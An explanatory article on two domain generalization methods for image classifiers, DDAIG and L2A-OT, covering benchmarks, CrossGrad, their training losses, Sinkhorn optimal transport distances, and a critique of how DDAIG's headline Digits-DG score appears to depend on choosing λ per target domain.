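# DDAIG and L2A-OT: Kaiyang Zhou's methods for generating unseen image domains

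## Domain shift, the benchmarks and earlier augmentation methods

DDAIG and L2A-OT are two methods for training image classifiers to work on kinds of images that their training data lacks. In each, a neural network learns to turn the training images into new kinds of images, and the classifier then trains on both the original and the new images. The methods belong to domain generalization (DG), a branch of machine learning. The survey *Domain Generalization* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2021) traces DG back to a 2011 paper on sorting blood cells. A program trained on samples from past patients did poorly on samples from new patients, whose data could not be collected in advance.

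*Deep Domain-Adversarial Image Generation for Domain Generalisation* (2020) presents DDAIG, and *Learning to Generate Novel Domains for Domain Generalization* (2020) presents L2A-OT. Kaiyang Zhou, a computer vision researcher, wrote both papers with Yongxin Yang, Timothy Hospedales and Tao Xiang. Zhou was at the University of Surrey when they came out and had moved to Nanyang Technological University in Singapore by 2021.

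### Domain shift

A domain is a distribution of images and their labels. Photos of animals and household things make up one domain, and sketches of the same things make up another. Domain shift is the difference between the distribution a model trained on and the one it meets in testing. Suppose a classifier learns to recognize dogs, horses and guitars from photos, cartoons and sketches, and then has to recognize them in paintings. A person could do this easily, but an ordinary classifier got only 77.0% of the paintings right in the experiments of Zhou and colleagues. Accuracy can fall much further. The survey describes an experiment by Torralba and Efros in which a classifier for people scored 99.6% on the image collection it came from and 11.8% on another.

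One remedy is domain adaptation, in which the developer collects images from the new domain (the target), usually without labels, and adjusts the model to them. In domain generalization (DG), the model learns only from one or more source domains and must then work on the target without adjustment. This is harder, and the case for it is mostly practical. If every combination of city and weather counts as a domain for a self-driving car, no one can collect images of each and update the model every time.

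### The test beds

The usual test is to leave one domain out. If a dataset has four domains, for example, the experimenter trains on three, tests on the fourth, repeats this with each domain as the target, and reports the average score. Both papers use this test on three datasets.

Digits-DG combines four sets of digit images: MNIST (handwritten), MNIST-M (the same digits blended with random patches of color), SVHN (house numbers from street photographs) and SYN (computer-generated digits in varying fonts). Zhou and colleagues drew 600 images per digit from each set, for a total of 24,000 images.

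PACS has 9,991 images in 7 classes: dog, elephant, giraffe, guitar, horse, house and person. Its domains are photos, art paintings, cartoons and sketches. Li, Yang and colleagues introduced it in *Deeper, Broader and Artier Domain Generalization* (2017) because they thought the existing benchmarks, which consisted of photos from different cameras or collections, were too easy. When a model was tested on a domain it wasn't trained on, accuracy fell by an average of 20.2 points in PACS, against 10.0 points in VLCS, an older photo-only benchmark. Yang and Hospedales co-wrote the PACS paper as well as the DDAIG and L2A-OT papers.

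Office-Home is larger, with about 15,500 images of everyday objects in 65 classes. *Deep Hashing Network for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Venkateswara, Eusebio and colleagues, 2017) introduced it for adaptation research, and DG researchers then adopted it. Its four domains are artistic depictions, clipart, product pictures from Amazon and ordinary photographs. Clipart differs most from the rest, according to the DDAIG paper. The other three differ less from one another, mainly in background and viewpoint.

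Every DG method has to beat the vanilla baseline, which is the same classifier trained on all the source domains pooled together, with no special technique. This baseline is also called empirical risk minimization (ERM). Li and colleagues found in 2017 that it beat every earlier DG method they tried on VLCS, and it has stayed hard to beat since. The two papers report the same scores for it, shown below.

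| Test bed | Vanilla accuracy on each held-out domain (%) | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Digits-DG | MNIST 95.8, MNIST-M 58.8, SVHN 61.7, SYN 78.6 | 73.7 |
| PACS | Photo 96.0, Art 77.0, Cartoon 75.9, Sketch 69.2 | 79.5 |
| Office-Home | Artistic 58.9, Clipart 49.4, Product 74.3, Real World 76.2 | 64.7 |

The Digits-DG average doesn't show that there is almost nothing to gain on MNIST and a great deal on MNIST-M. The 96.0% for photos in PACS may overstate generalization. On PACS and Office-Home, the classifier starts from a network already trained on ImageNet, a huge collection of labeled photos, so photos are hardly an unseen domain for it. The baseline also depends heavily on the network. Li and colleagues got a PACS average of 67.05% with AlexNet, an older network, while Zhou and colleagues got 79.5% with ResNet-18. Training details differ too, but that gap is larger than the improvement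 from most DG methods.

The fourth test bed is person re-identification, the task of finding the same person in pictures from other cameras. Market1501 has 32,668 images of 1,501 people from 6 cameras, and DukeMTMC-reID has 36,411 images of 1,812 people from 8. Each camera counts as a domain. Training uses one dataset and testing uses the other, so no person appears in both. Each person is a class during training, but these classes don't apply to the new people in the test set. The system therefore ranks a gallery of pictures by how close their features (the network's internal numerical description of an image) are to those of the query picture.

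One way to score such a ranking is rank-1 accuracy, the share of queries for which the top picture shows the right person. This ignores everything below the first hit, and a query in Market1501 has 14.8 correct matches on average, according to *Person Re-identification Meets Image Search* (2015). Hence mean average precision (mAP). For one query, go down the ranking, and at each correct picture note the precision so far, meaning the fraction of pictures up to that point that are correct. The average of these numbers is the query's average precision, and mAP is the mean over all queries. In the notation of *Re-identification = Retrieval + Verification* (2020), with slightly simplified symbols,

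$$AP = \sum_x \text{precision}_x\,(\text{recall}_x - \text{recall}_{x-1}),$$

where recall is the fraction of all correct pictures found by rank $x$. Say a query has three correct matches and the system puts them at ranks 1, 3 and 6. The precisions are 1, 2/3 and 1/2, and the average precision is 0.72. A system that puts them at ranks 1, 10 and 20 gets 0.45, though rank-1 accuracy would treat the two as equal. The vanilla baseline reaches an mAP of 26.7% when it goes from Market1501 to Duke and 26.1% in the other direction, with rank-1 accuracies of 48.5% and 57.7%.

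### Choosing a model without seeing the target

Training a model requires choosing hyperparameters, such as the learning rate or the weight of each term in the loss, and deciding which checkpoint to keep as the final model. In ordinary machine learning, researchers make these choices using held-out data from the same distribution as the test data. In DG, by definition, they have no such data. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) argued in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* that a DG method is incomplete without a rule for making these choices, and they described three such rules.

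- **Source validation.** Set aside part of each source domain, pool these parts, and keep the model that scores best on them. This assumes that source and target are fairly similar.
- **A held-out source domain.** With three source domains, train three models with the same hyperparameters, each without one of the domains, and test each on the domain it missed. Pick the hyperparameters with the best average and retrain on all three. The assumption here is that source and target domains are draws from one larger population of domains.
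- **The oracle.** Choose by accuracy on data from the target domain itself.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not consider oracle selection a valid benchmarking method, because it uses data from the target domain, which DG is supposed to do without. They still report oracle results, but they limit each method to 20 evaluations on the target domain, one per hyperparameter setting, and do not allow checkpoint selection.

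Source validation is the common choice. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) reserves 20% of each source domain for it, and *One-Step Generalization Ratio Guided Optimization for Domain Generalization* (2026) uses it on PACS and Office-Home, among others. It keeps test information out, but it may not work very well. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) adopts it for that reason, but cautions that accuracy on source data and accuracy on the target are not reliably correlated. For L2A-OT, Zhou and colleagues tuned the loss weights on source validation data. The DDAIG paper does not state a rule, which affects how its scores can be interpreted.

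### Why not align the domains?

Most DG methods before 2020 borrowed an idea from domain adaptation. They trained the network to produce features with the same distribution for every source domain. Researchers hoped that if the features had the same distribution for photos and cartoons, they would also have it for an unseen domain such as paintings.

In domain adaptation, a 2010 theorem by Ben-David and colleagues supports aligning the source and target distributions. It bounds the target error by the source error plus a measure of the distance between the two distributions, so bringing them closer lowers the bound. Zhou and colleagues point out in the L2A-OT paper that this argument does not carry over to domain generalization (DG). A DG method has no target data, so it can only bring the source domains closer to each other, which does not necessarily bring them closer to the target. For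 example, features that fit photos, cartoons and sketches perfectly may still fail on paintings.

Shankar, Piratla and colleagues (2018), in *Generalizing Across Domains via Cross-Gradient Training*, had already described how this could happen in the popular variant where a domain classifier predicts the domain from the features and the network is trained to prevent it from succeeding. If the last layer of features contains only the scores for each label, the domain classifier can get little information from them, and the network still labels the training data correctly, so both goals are met. But the earlier layers may have overfitted to each source domain, and nothing in the training would reveal it.

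Meta-learning is the other approach that Zhou and colleagues reject. It splits the source domains into two groups and simulates the real domain shift by updating the model on one group so that its error on the other falls. They object, on similar grounds, that the simulation uses only the original source domains, so the model can overfit to them. They add that it is hard to diagnose how such a method improves results.

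The benchmark results support the objection to alignment quite well. In the comparisons that Zhou and colleagues ran on PACS, two alignment methods, CCSA and MMD-AAE, averaged 79.4% and 77.0%, no better than the vanilla baseline's 79.5%. On Digits-DG they gained less than a point over the baseline. The results for meta-learning are stronger. MetaReg and Epi-FCR, which the L2A-OT paper classes as meta-learning methods, had published PACS averages of 81.7% and 81.5%, clearly above the baseline, though MetaReg had some extra training data. The objection to meta-learning therefore shows only that it comes without a guarantee, which is also true of any method trained only on source images, including DDAIG and L2A-OT.

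### More domains instead

The alternative is to train on more domains. Some evidence that this helps comes from speech recognition, where each speaker is a domain. In experiments by Shankar and colleagues, a plain model recognized 62.2% of spoken commands from new speakers after training on 40 speakers, and 88.3% after training on more than a thousand. However, more speakers also meant more recordings, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of adding speakers.

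The L2A-OT paper has a cleaner test of whether more source domains help, because it keeps the number of training images fixed. On MNIST-M, the vanilla classifier scored 54.6%, 59.1% or 45.2% with two source domains, depending on the pair, for an average of 53.0%. With all three it scored 57.1%. More domains helped on average, but the best pair (MNIST and SYN) still beat all three. The choice of domains also matters, and in DG nobody knows beforehand which one the target will resemble.

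Collecting images from new domains is expensive, so researchers would like to generate them. Ordinary data augmentation makes new training images by flipping or cropping existing ones and keeping their labels, but this does little to make a photo look like a painting. Domain randomization, which comes from robotics, goes further. Researchers training a robot in a computer simulation randomly vary the colors, textures, backgrounds and lighting, hoping that the real world will look like one more variation. But this method needs a simulator, which most image collections don't have.

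### CrossGrad

CrossGrad, the method of Shankar and colleagues, needs only the source images and their domain labels. Shankar and colleagues assume that a domain, such as a font, has underlying continuous features, such as slant, and that these features and the class label (which letter it is) together produce the image. If the training fonts cover the range of these features reasonably well, a new font is a new combination of them, and a model could prepare for it by training on images with slightly altered domain features.

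Nobody can adjust those features directly, so CrossGrad uses a domain classifier as a guide. Write $J_d(x, d)$ for the domain classifier's loss on an image $x$ from domain $d$; it is large when the classifier gets the domain wrong. The gradient of this loss with respect to the image gives, for every pixel, the direction and relative strength of the change that raises the loss fastest. CrossGrad adds a small multiple of it to the image:

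$$x_d = x + \varepsilon\, \nabla_x J_d(x, d).$$

The new image looks less like its own domain to the domain classifier, and it keeps its label $y$. The label classifier, with loss $J_l$, then trains on a weighted mixture of old and new:

$$(1-\alpha)\, J_l(x, y) + \alpha\, J_l(x_d, y).$$

If the domain classifier relies on the shape of the letter as well as the font, the gradient will alter the letter, and the label will be wrong. CrossGrad therefore also does the reverse, hence the "cross" in its name. It shifts each image along the gradient of the label loss, $x_l = x + \varepsilon\, \nabla_x J_l(x, y)$, and trains the domain classifier to give the original domain for the shifted image too, so the classifier learns to disregard changes that affect the label. CrossGrad also keeps the step $\varepsilon$ small, because a large one could still change the label.

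CrossGrad improved on the baseline in all four tasks in its paper. For instance, accuracy rose from 68.5% to 72.6% on characters in unseen fonts and from 82.5% to 88.6% on the handwriting of unseen writers. Much of the gain came from ordinary adversarial training. A control that used this alone, shifting images only along the label gradient, reached 71.4% and 86.3%. The domain gradient accounts for the remaining 1.2 and 2.3 points.

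CrossGrad also helped most when there were few training domains. In the speech task, the gain was 2.3 points with 40 speakers and disappeared with a thousand. On rotated digits, CrossGrad did best or tied for best when the unseen angle lay between training angles, but did worse than the control at the two extremes, 0 and 75 degrees. The authors attribute this to the gradient not pointing outside the range of the training domains. This limit is a problem for DG because paintings, for example, need not lie between photos and sketches.

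Zhou and colleagues object to the size and kind of changes that gradient-based methods such as CrossGrad make to an image. Adding a gradient to an image is a technique from adversarial attacks, which are designed to fool a classifier without a human noticing. They write in the DDAIG paper that the resulting changes resemble salt-and-pepper noise and cannot produce a new style or font. In their experiments, CrossGrad beat the vanilla baseline on Digits-DG (75.8% against 73.7%) and PACS (80.7% against 79.5%), but not on Office-Home (64.4% against 64.7%), and it made almost no difference to mAP in re-identification.

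Differences that seem small to a person can be large for a network, as the L2A-OT paper says in defense of its own images, so how faint a change looks is not decisive by itself. Better evidence comes from a plot in the same paper of how a network represents the images, where CrossGrad's new domains largely overlap with the originals. But Shankar and colleagues kept the changes small on purpose, to protect the labels. Bigger changes require another way to protect the labels, and both DDAIG and L2A-OT do this through the losses that train their generator networks.

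## DDAIG: learned changes that fool a domain classifier

Like CrossGrad, DDAIG (Deep Domain-Adversarial Image Generation) adds something to an image so that a domain classifier no longer recognizes the image's domain. CrossGrad adds a gradient, whereas DDAIG trains a neural network to compute what to add. Zhou and colleagues call this network DoTNet, for domain transformation network. DDAIG trains a label classifier and a domain classifier at the same time, as CrossGrad does. Only the label classifier is used after training.

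### One training step

Each step starts with a random batch of source images. Every image $x$ comes with a class label $y$ and a domain label $d$. DoTNet, written $T$, takes the image and outputs an array of the same dimensions, and the new image is

$$\tilde{x} = x + \lambda\, T(x).$$

$\lambda$ sets the strength of the change. Zhou and colleagues give its typical range as 0.1 to 0.7. DoTNet's last layer only outputs values between −1 and 1, so no pixel value can change by more than $\lambda$. CrossGrad has a similar setting, $\varepsilon$, but it was meant to keep the change small, whereas DDAIG's changes are meant to be visible to people.

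DoTNet learns first. Its loss is

$$J_L(\tilde{x}, y) - J_D(\tilde{x}, d),$$

where $J_L$ is the label classifier's loss and $J_D$ the domain classifier's. Training lowers the whole expression. So it lowers the label loss, which should keep a dog recognizable as a dog, and raises the domain loss, which should make a photo harder to recognize as a photo. The two classifiers don't change during this update. They only supply the gradients.

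Next, the updated DoTNet transforms the same batch again, and the label classifier trains on a weighted mixture of original and new images, as in CrossGrad. Zhou and colleagues fix the weight $\alpha$ at 0.5, so the original and new images count equally.

Finally the domain classifier trains to name the source domain of the original images. It never trains on generated ones.

Early in training, DoTNet's output is close to random and the classifiers that guide it are still poor. DDAIG therefore has a warm-up period in which the label classifier trains on original images only, while the other two networks train as usual. On PACS, the warm-up lasted 3 of the 25 epochs (passes through the training data).

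DDAIG resembles a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network generates images and another, the discriminator, tries to tell them from real ones. But a GAN's discriminator also trains on the generated images, so it can learn to recognize the changes that fool it, whereas DDAIG's domain classifier trains only on original images and cannot. This is a weakness because, as adversarial attacks show, altered images can easily mislead a network. A high domain loss is therefore not good evidence, by itself, that an image belongs to a new domain.

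### Inside DoTNet

DoTNet is a convolutional network that keeps the image at full resolution throughout. A convolutional layer and a series of residual blocks (pairs of convolutional layers whose input is added to their output) first extract features at each position. The network then averages these features over the whole image and attaches the average to the features at every position, so the change at one pixel can depend on the whole image. Two more layers combine the local and averaged features and produce the change.

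Outputting a change to an image is easier for the network than outputting a complete image. Zhou and colleagues note that directly generating high-dimensional data such as color images is often difficult. The change is added to the original image, so the original is always part of the result.

The framework also works with other designs, as long as gradients can pass through them. The label and domain classifiers use the same architecture, which is a small four-layer network trained from scratch for digits and the pretrained ResNet-18 for PACS and Office-Home.

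### Where the loss pushes the images

If cartoons are one of the source domains, DoTNet could learn to turn photos into cartoons, which would fool the domain classifier without producing anything new. Zhou and colleagues argue that a domain classifier with several classes has an advantage here over a GAN's discriminator, which has only two (real and fake). Their argument is about gradients and can be checked by hand.

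With three source domains, the domain classifier gives an image three scores, called logits, and converts them into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{e^{z_1} + e^{z_2} + e^{z_3}}.$$

For an image from domain 1, the domain loss is $-\log p_1$. According to Zhou and colleagues, raising this loss pushes $z_1$ down while giving "equal gradients" to $z_2$ and $z_3$, so neither of the wrong domains dominates. The derivatives are

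$$\frac{\partial(-\log p_1)}{\partial z_1} = p_1 - 1, \qquad \frac{\partial(-\log p_1)}{\partial z_2} = p_2, \qquad \frac{\partial(-\log p_1)}{\partial z_3} = p_3.$$

So the push toward each wrong domain equals the probability that the classifier already gives it. The two pushes are equal only when $z_2 = z_3$. An image with logits of 2, 1 and 0 has probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, so the push toward the second domain is 2.7 times as strong as the push toward the third. One step of size 1 along these gradients changes the logits to about 1.67, 1.24 and 0.09. The pushes become 0.352 and 0.111, which increases the ratio to 3.2. An image that looks a little more like a cartoon than a sketch is therefore pushed mainly toward cartoons.

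In practice, DoTNet changes pixels, not logits, and the label loss acts on the same pixels, so real images don't necessarily follow this path. But the reason Zhou and colleagues give for expecting balance is wrong.

Even if the gradients were equal, there would be another problem. The domain loss, which DoTNet is trained to increase, depends only on $p_1$ and has no upper limit. If DoTNet changes a photo so that the domain classifier finds all three domains equally likely, the loss is $-\ln(1/3)$, or 1.10. If the classifier instead gives 98% to cartoon and 1% each to photo and sketch, the loss is 4.61. It is also 4.61 if the classifier gives 1% to photo and 49.5% to each of the others. The loss therefore doesn't prevent DoTNet from turning one source domain into another, and a convincing cartoon scores higher than an image between the domains. A giraffe photo turned into a cartoon may still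 be useful as an additional labeled cartoon, but it isn't the new domain that DDAIG is meant to supply.

Zhou and colleagues have some evidence that DoTNet does not mostly turn images from one source domain into another. They plotted features of original and generated PACS images with t-SNE, a method that lays out high-dimensional data on a plane so that close neighbors stay close. The source domains were art, cartoons and photos, and the generated images lay in the empty space around them. If DoTNet had mostly been turning photos into cartoons, the images generated from photos should have landed among the cartoons.

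I would not read much more than that into the plots, since t-SNE does not preserve distances between clusters.

The plotted features also seem to come from the domain classifier (the paper's term is "the domain space"), and a network that never trained on generated images might give them unusual features no matter what they look like. Even if the generated images are far from the sources, they may not be close to the sketches that the label classifier would be tested on.

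In one example, DoTNet added green and pink to the background behind an elephant and strengthened the texture of its skin. Unlike CrossGrad's speckle, these changes follow the content of the picture. But they only affect color and texture, and paintings and sketches also differ from photos in other ways.

### Accuracy on unseen domains

DDAIG had the highest average in the paper's comparisons on all three classification test beds.

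| Test bed | Vanilla (%) | CrossGrad (%) | DDAIG (%) | DDAIG's gain over vanilla (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits-DG | 73.7 | 75.8 | 77.6 | 3.9 |
| PACS | 79.5 | 80.7 | 83.1 | 3.6 |
| Office-Home | 64.7 | 64.4 | 65.5 | 0.8 |

Each score is an average over five runs. On Digits-DG, DDAIG improves most where the baseline is weakest, gaining 6.9 points on SVHN and 5.3 on MNIST-M, compared with 2.4 on SYN and 0.8 on MNIST. Some of the SVHN gain seems easy to get, because CrossGrad and the two alignment methods also beat the baseline there by at least 3.3 points. DDAIG's result on MNIST-M stands out more, because CrossGrad gained 2.3 points there and the alignment methods did slightly worse than the baseline.

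The results on PACS, with 95% confidence intervals, are as follows.

| Held-out domain | Vanilla (%) | CrossGrad (%) | DDAIG (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Art | 77.0 ± 0.6 | 79.8 ± 0.8 | 84.2 ± 0.3 |
| Cartoon | 75.9 ± 0.6 | 76.8 ± 0.8 | 78.1 ± 0.6 |
| Photo | 96.0 ± 0.1 | 96.0 ± 0.2 | 95.3 ± 0.4 |
| Sketch | 69.2 ± 0.6 | 70.2 ± 0.4 | 74.7 ± 0.8 |

The gains on art and sketches are well outside the intervals. The drop on photos is small but probably real, as the intervals for DDAIG and the baseline don't overlap. Perhaps the pretrained network already handles photos very well, and training on altered images makes it slightly worse at them. D-SAM, a DG method from 2018, beat DDAIG on sketches with a published score of 77.8%, though its average over the four domains was only 80.7%.

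On Office-Home, nearly all of the gain comes from Clipart, where accuracy rose from 49.4% to 52.3%. Accuracy on the other three domains changed by at most 0.3 points, in both directions, with overlapping confidence intervals. Zhou and colleagues attribute the strong baseline to how little those three domains differ. One of the main differences is viewpoint, which adding color and texture does little to imitate.

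Zhou and colleagues tested DDAIG on person re-identification using OSNet, a network designed for the task. DDAIG raised mAP from 26.7% to 28.6% when the network was trained on Market1501 and tested on Duke, and from 26.1% to 29.0% in the other direction. Rank-1 accuracy rose by 2.1 and 3.2 points, respectively. CrossGrad raised mAP by 0.4 and 0.2 points, but lowered rank-1 accuracy by a point from Duke to Market1501. DDAIG's gains are modest but appear in both directions and on every measure. The paper gives no confidence intervals for them.

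### Generated images alone, and rotated digits

On Digits-DG, DDAIG's generated images helped only when combined with the originals. Zhou and colleagues reported an average accuracy of 73.7% from training on the originals alone, 72.9% from the generated images alone, and 77.6% from both together.

The 72.9% also indicates that most of the generated digits still looked like the right digits. DoTNet's only check on whether a generated 7 is still a 7 is the label classifier, which is learning from those same images. In principle, the two networks could come to use some texture that stands for "7" but means nothing to a person. A classifier that had learned such a code would fail on real digits, and this one did almost as well on them as the baseline.

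Zhou and colleagues did not test DoTNet against random changes of similar strength, such as random shifts in color. Without that comparison, it is hard to say how much of the improvement comes from learning the changes and how much any visible variation would produce. The comparison with CrossGrad doesn't settle this, because CrossGrad's changes are much fainter.

Zhou and colleagues also tested DDAIG on rotation, which is hard to imitate by adding something to each pixel. They trained on MNIST-M, SVHN and SYN and tested on rotated MNIST digits. They also tried a version with a spatial transformer network in front of DoTNet. The spatial transformer learns which geometric transformation to apply, such as a rotation.

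| Rotation of the test digits | CrossGrad (%) | DDAIG (%) | DDAIG with spatial transformer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 96.7 | 96.6 | 96.4 |
| 20° | 82.7 | 87.7 | 87.7 |
| 30° | 65.1 | 72.1 | 76.7 |
| 40° | 45.6 | 54.1 | 61.1 |
| 50° | 30.1 | 40.3 | 46.6 |

The spatial transformer helps from 30 degrees on, and adds 6.3 points at 50 degrees. More surprisingly, plain DDAIG beats CrossGrad by 10.2 points at that angle. Zhou and colleagues take this as a sign that DoTNet changes more than style. Alternatively, a classifier trained on stronger variation of any kind may classify distorted digits better.

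The experiment shows that DDAIG can be extended, but it is a weaker test of generalization because the researchers added a component for geometric changes and then tested on a geometric change. Someone who expects rotated digits could rotate the training images at random, and the paper doesn't compare against that or against the vanilla baseline.

### How the choice of λ affects the headline score

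Zhou and colleagues also tested four values of $\lambda$ on Digits-DG. The last two rows below, added here, give the best score in each column and the scores the paper reports as its main result.

| Setting | MNIST | MNIST-M | SVHN | SYN | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0.1 | 96.3 | 62.3 | **68.6** | 79.8 | 76.8 |
| λ = 0.3 | 96.4 | 61.9 | 68.0 | **81.0** | 76.8 |
| λ = 0.5 | **96.6** | 61.2 | 68.0 | 80.5 | 76.6 |
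| λ = 0.7 | 96.4 | **64.1** | 65.9 | 80.8 | 76.8 |
| Best λ for each target | 96.6 | 64.1 | 68.6 | 81.0 | 77.6 |
| Main result | 96.6 | 64.1 | 68.6 | 81.0 | 77.6 |

No single $\lambda$ reaches 77.6%. The main result matches the best value for each target domain, taken separately, in all four columns.

Using a different $\lambda$ for each target can be legitimate. Leaving one domain out means training a separate model for each target, on different source domains, and a researcher could choose $\lambda$ for each model with source validation data. Zhou and colleagues did set aside 20% of each digit domain for validation. But source validation would have had to pick the best of four values for the target all four times. If it carried no information about the target, the chance of that would be 1 in 256. It probably carries some, but that result would still be surprising. Zhou and colleagues more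 likely used the target scores to choose which $\lambda$ to report. That would be oracle selection, which Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz reject. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* warns more generally that the current DG protocol may leak information about the test data.

The paper gives a typical range for $\lambda$ but does not explain how the researchers chose its value. Zhou later included DDAIG in *Dassl*, a software toolbox for domain adaptation and generalization. Its introductory documentation explains how to set hyperparameters through configuration files, the command line or default values, but not how the researchers chose the values in the paper.

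A fairer figure for DDAIG on Digits-DG is thus about 76.8%, which any of three fixed values of $\lambda$ would have given. This reduces the gain over the vanilla baseline from 3.9 points to 3.1, but the gain is still solid because every $\lambda$ in the table beats the baseline on every domain. The lead over CrossGrad shrinks proportionally more, from 1.8 points to 1.0. If Zhou and colleagues tuned CrossGrad's step size on the target in the same way, the original 1.8 would be the fairer comparison, but they don't report whether they did.

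There is no such table for PACS or Office-Home. An effect of the same size would leave most of the 3.6-point gain on PACS intact, but it could cancel the entire average gain of 0.8 points on Office-Home. Even the 2.9-point gain on Clipart is no larger than the difference between the results with the best and worst $\lambda$ on MNIST-M.

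## L2A-OT: new domains by maximizing optimal transport distance

L2A-OT (Learning to Augment by Optimal Transport) also trains a generator together with a label classifier, but it measures novelty by batch instead of by image. DDAIG counts an image as new if a domain classifier fails to recognize its source domain. In L2A-OT, Zhou and colleagues train the generator to increase the distance between a batch of generated images and a batch of source images.

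### The generator and its four losses

The generator, $G$, takes an image and a domain label and outputs a complete new image, whereas DoTNet outputs a change to add to the original. Giving the network a domain label is an idea from image translation. In *StarGAN*, Choi, Choi and colleagues (2017) trained a single network to translate pictures among several existing domains, such as faces with black, blond or brown hair. Earlier methods needed a separate network for each direction between each pair of domains, or twelve networks for four domains.

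StarGAN has example images of every domain it translates into, but L2A-OT adds labels for novel domains that have none. A label such as "novel domain 2" therefore has no meaning at the start of training and acquires one only as the generator is trained on the losses. By default, there are as many novel domains as source domains.

Write $X_k$ for a batch of images from source domain $k$, $n$ for the label of a novel domain, and $d$ for the distance between two batches. The novelty loss is

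$$L_{\text{novel}} = -d\big(G(X_k, n),\, X_k\big).$$

Training lowers losses, so the minus sign makes it raise the distance between the generated images and their source. This loss alone would allow all the novel domains to be the same. The diversity loss therefore does the same for pairs of novel domains $m$ and $n$:

$$L_{\text{diverse}} = -d\big(G(X_j, m),\, G(X_k, n)\big).$$

The easiest way to get far from a set of photos is to destroy them, and the other two losses are there to prevent this. The cycle-consistency loss, which StarGAN also has, requires the generator to be able to undo its own work. The generator takes the new image, this time with the label of the original domain, and must reproduce the original:

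$$L_{\text{cycle}} = \lVert G(G(X_k, n), k) - X_k \rVert_1.$$

The double bars with the subscript 1 stand for the sum of the absolute differences between pixels. However, an image can be recoverable but unrecognizable, since a generator could shuffle the pixels in a fixed order and then undo the shuffle perfectly. L2A-OT therefore adds a classification loss, $L_{\text{class}}$, under which a classifier already trained on the source domains must still assign the original label to the new image.

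This classifier does not change while the generator trains, so the two networks can't jointly learn an arbitrary way to encode the labels in images, which was possible in principle in DDAIG. However, the classification loss penalizes the generator for any image that the source-trained classifier gets wrong, and a new classifier could learn the most from those images. If photos and cartoons are the sources and the classifier can't recognize sketches, the loss discourages sketch-like images.

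The full objective for the generator is

$$L_G = \lambda_{\text{domain}}(L_{\text{novel}} + L_{\text{diverse}}) + \lambda_{\text{cycle}} L_{\text{cycle}} + \lambda_{\text{class}} L_{\text{class}}.$$

Zhou and colleagues kept $\lambda_{\text{class}}$ at 1 and tried 0.5, 1 and 2 for $\lambda_{\text{domain}}$ and 10 and 20 for $\lambda_{\text{cycle}}$. They chose among the six combinations using source validation data.

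Each training step starts with a batch from every source domain, with 42 images per domain for digits and 8 for PACS. The generator maps each source domain's images to a different novel domain, and its weights are updated to lower $L_G$. The label classifier, which is separate from the fixed classifier that checks the labels, then trains on a weighted mixture of the original and generated images, as in DDAIG. Only the label classifier is needed after training.

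### Measuring the distance between two domains

Optimal transport treats two distributions as two piles of earth and asks how cheaply one can be turned into the other. For two batches of equal size, every image in one batch carries an equal share of the earth, and the problem is to match the images in one batch with those in the other at the lowest average cost. Suppose each batch has two images, with these costs:

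| | Generated image 1 | Generated image 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Original image 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Original image 2 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

Matching 1 with 1 and 2 with 2 gives (0.2 + 0.4)/2 = 0.3. The other matching gives (0.8 + 0.6)/2 = 0.7. Images may also be split between partners, but any split gives a value between these two, so the optimal transport distance is 0.3.

Finding the best matching gets slow for larger batches, and training has to do it at every step. Cuturi (2013), in *Sinkhorn Distances*, made the problem much faster by adding a term that favors spreading the weight over many pairs. If $M_{ij}$ is the share of weight on the pair $i, j$ and $C_{ij}$ its cost, the matching is now the one that minimizes

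$$\sum_{ij} M_{ij} C_{ij} - \frac{1}{\lambda} h(M),$$

where $h(M)$ is the entropy of the matching, which is highest when the weight is spread evenly. (This $\lambda$ has nothing to do with the loss weights above.) The Sinkhorn distance is the transport cost of that matching, without the entropy term. A simple procedure that alternately rescales the rows and columns of a matrix finds it, and graphics processors do this very quickly.

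The Sinkhorn distance only approximates the exact one. In the example, with $\lambda = 5$, the matching with the smaller distance gets about 88% of the weight and the other gets 12%, so the result is 0.35 instead of 0.3. The Sinkhorn distance never falls below the exact one, and on MNIST digits Cuturi found it about 10% too high even for large $\lambda$.

The smoothed distance from a set of images to itself is also usually above zero. Feydy, Séjourné and colleagues (2018) showed in *Interpolating between Optimal Transport and MMD using Sinkhorn Divergences* that when a model learns to imitate a distribution by minimizing such a distance, the imitation is less spread out than the original. Small batches cause a related problem. Two random batches from the same domain contain different photos, so the distance between them isn't zero.

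The remedy is to subtract the distances within each domain. L2A-OT takes its version from Salimans, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Improving GANs Using Optimal Transport*:

$$d(A, B) = 2\,E[W(A, B)] - E[W(A, A')] - E[W(B, B')].$$

$W$ is the Sinkhorn distance, $A$ and $A'$ are independent batches from one domain, $B$ and $B'$ are independent batches from the other, and $E$ is the average over such batches. If the average distance is 0.3 between original and generated batches, as in the example, 0.1 between two original batches, and 0.2 between two generated batches, then $d$ = 0.6 − 0.1 − 0.2 = 0.3. If both domains were the same, the three averages would be equal and $d$ would be zero.

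That leaves the cost of matching one image with another. Comparing pixels would be a poor choice, because moving a dog slightly to the left changes many pixels and leaves the domain as it was. L2A-OT compares features instead. If $\phi(x)$ is the list of features a network computes for image $x$, the cost is the cosine distance

$$c(x, y) = 1 - \frac{\phi(x) \cdot \phi(y)}{\lVert \phi(x) \rVert\, \lVert \phi(y) \rVert},$$

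which is 0 if the two lists point in the same direction and 1 if they are at right angles. The features come from a network that learned to tell the source domains apart and then stays fixed. Such a network has reason to pick up style and little reason to pick up whether the picture shows a dog or a horse, so the distance should mostly reflect style.

Salimans and colleagues kept training their feature network against the generator rather than keeping it fixed. Their score for image quality was 8.47 with this learned cost, against 4.93 with a fixed cosine cost on raw pixels. Their aim was the reverse of L2A-OT's, since they wanted generated images to match real ones, and a network of fixed domain features is better than raw pixels. But a fixed network is still easy to fool, as DDAIG's domain classifier is, because it never learns to ignore the changes that fool it.

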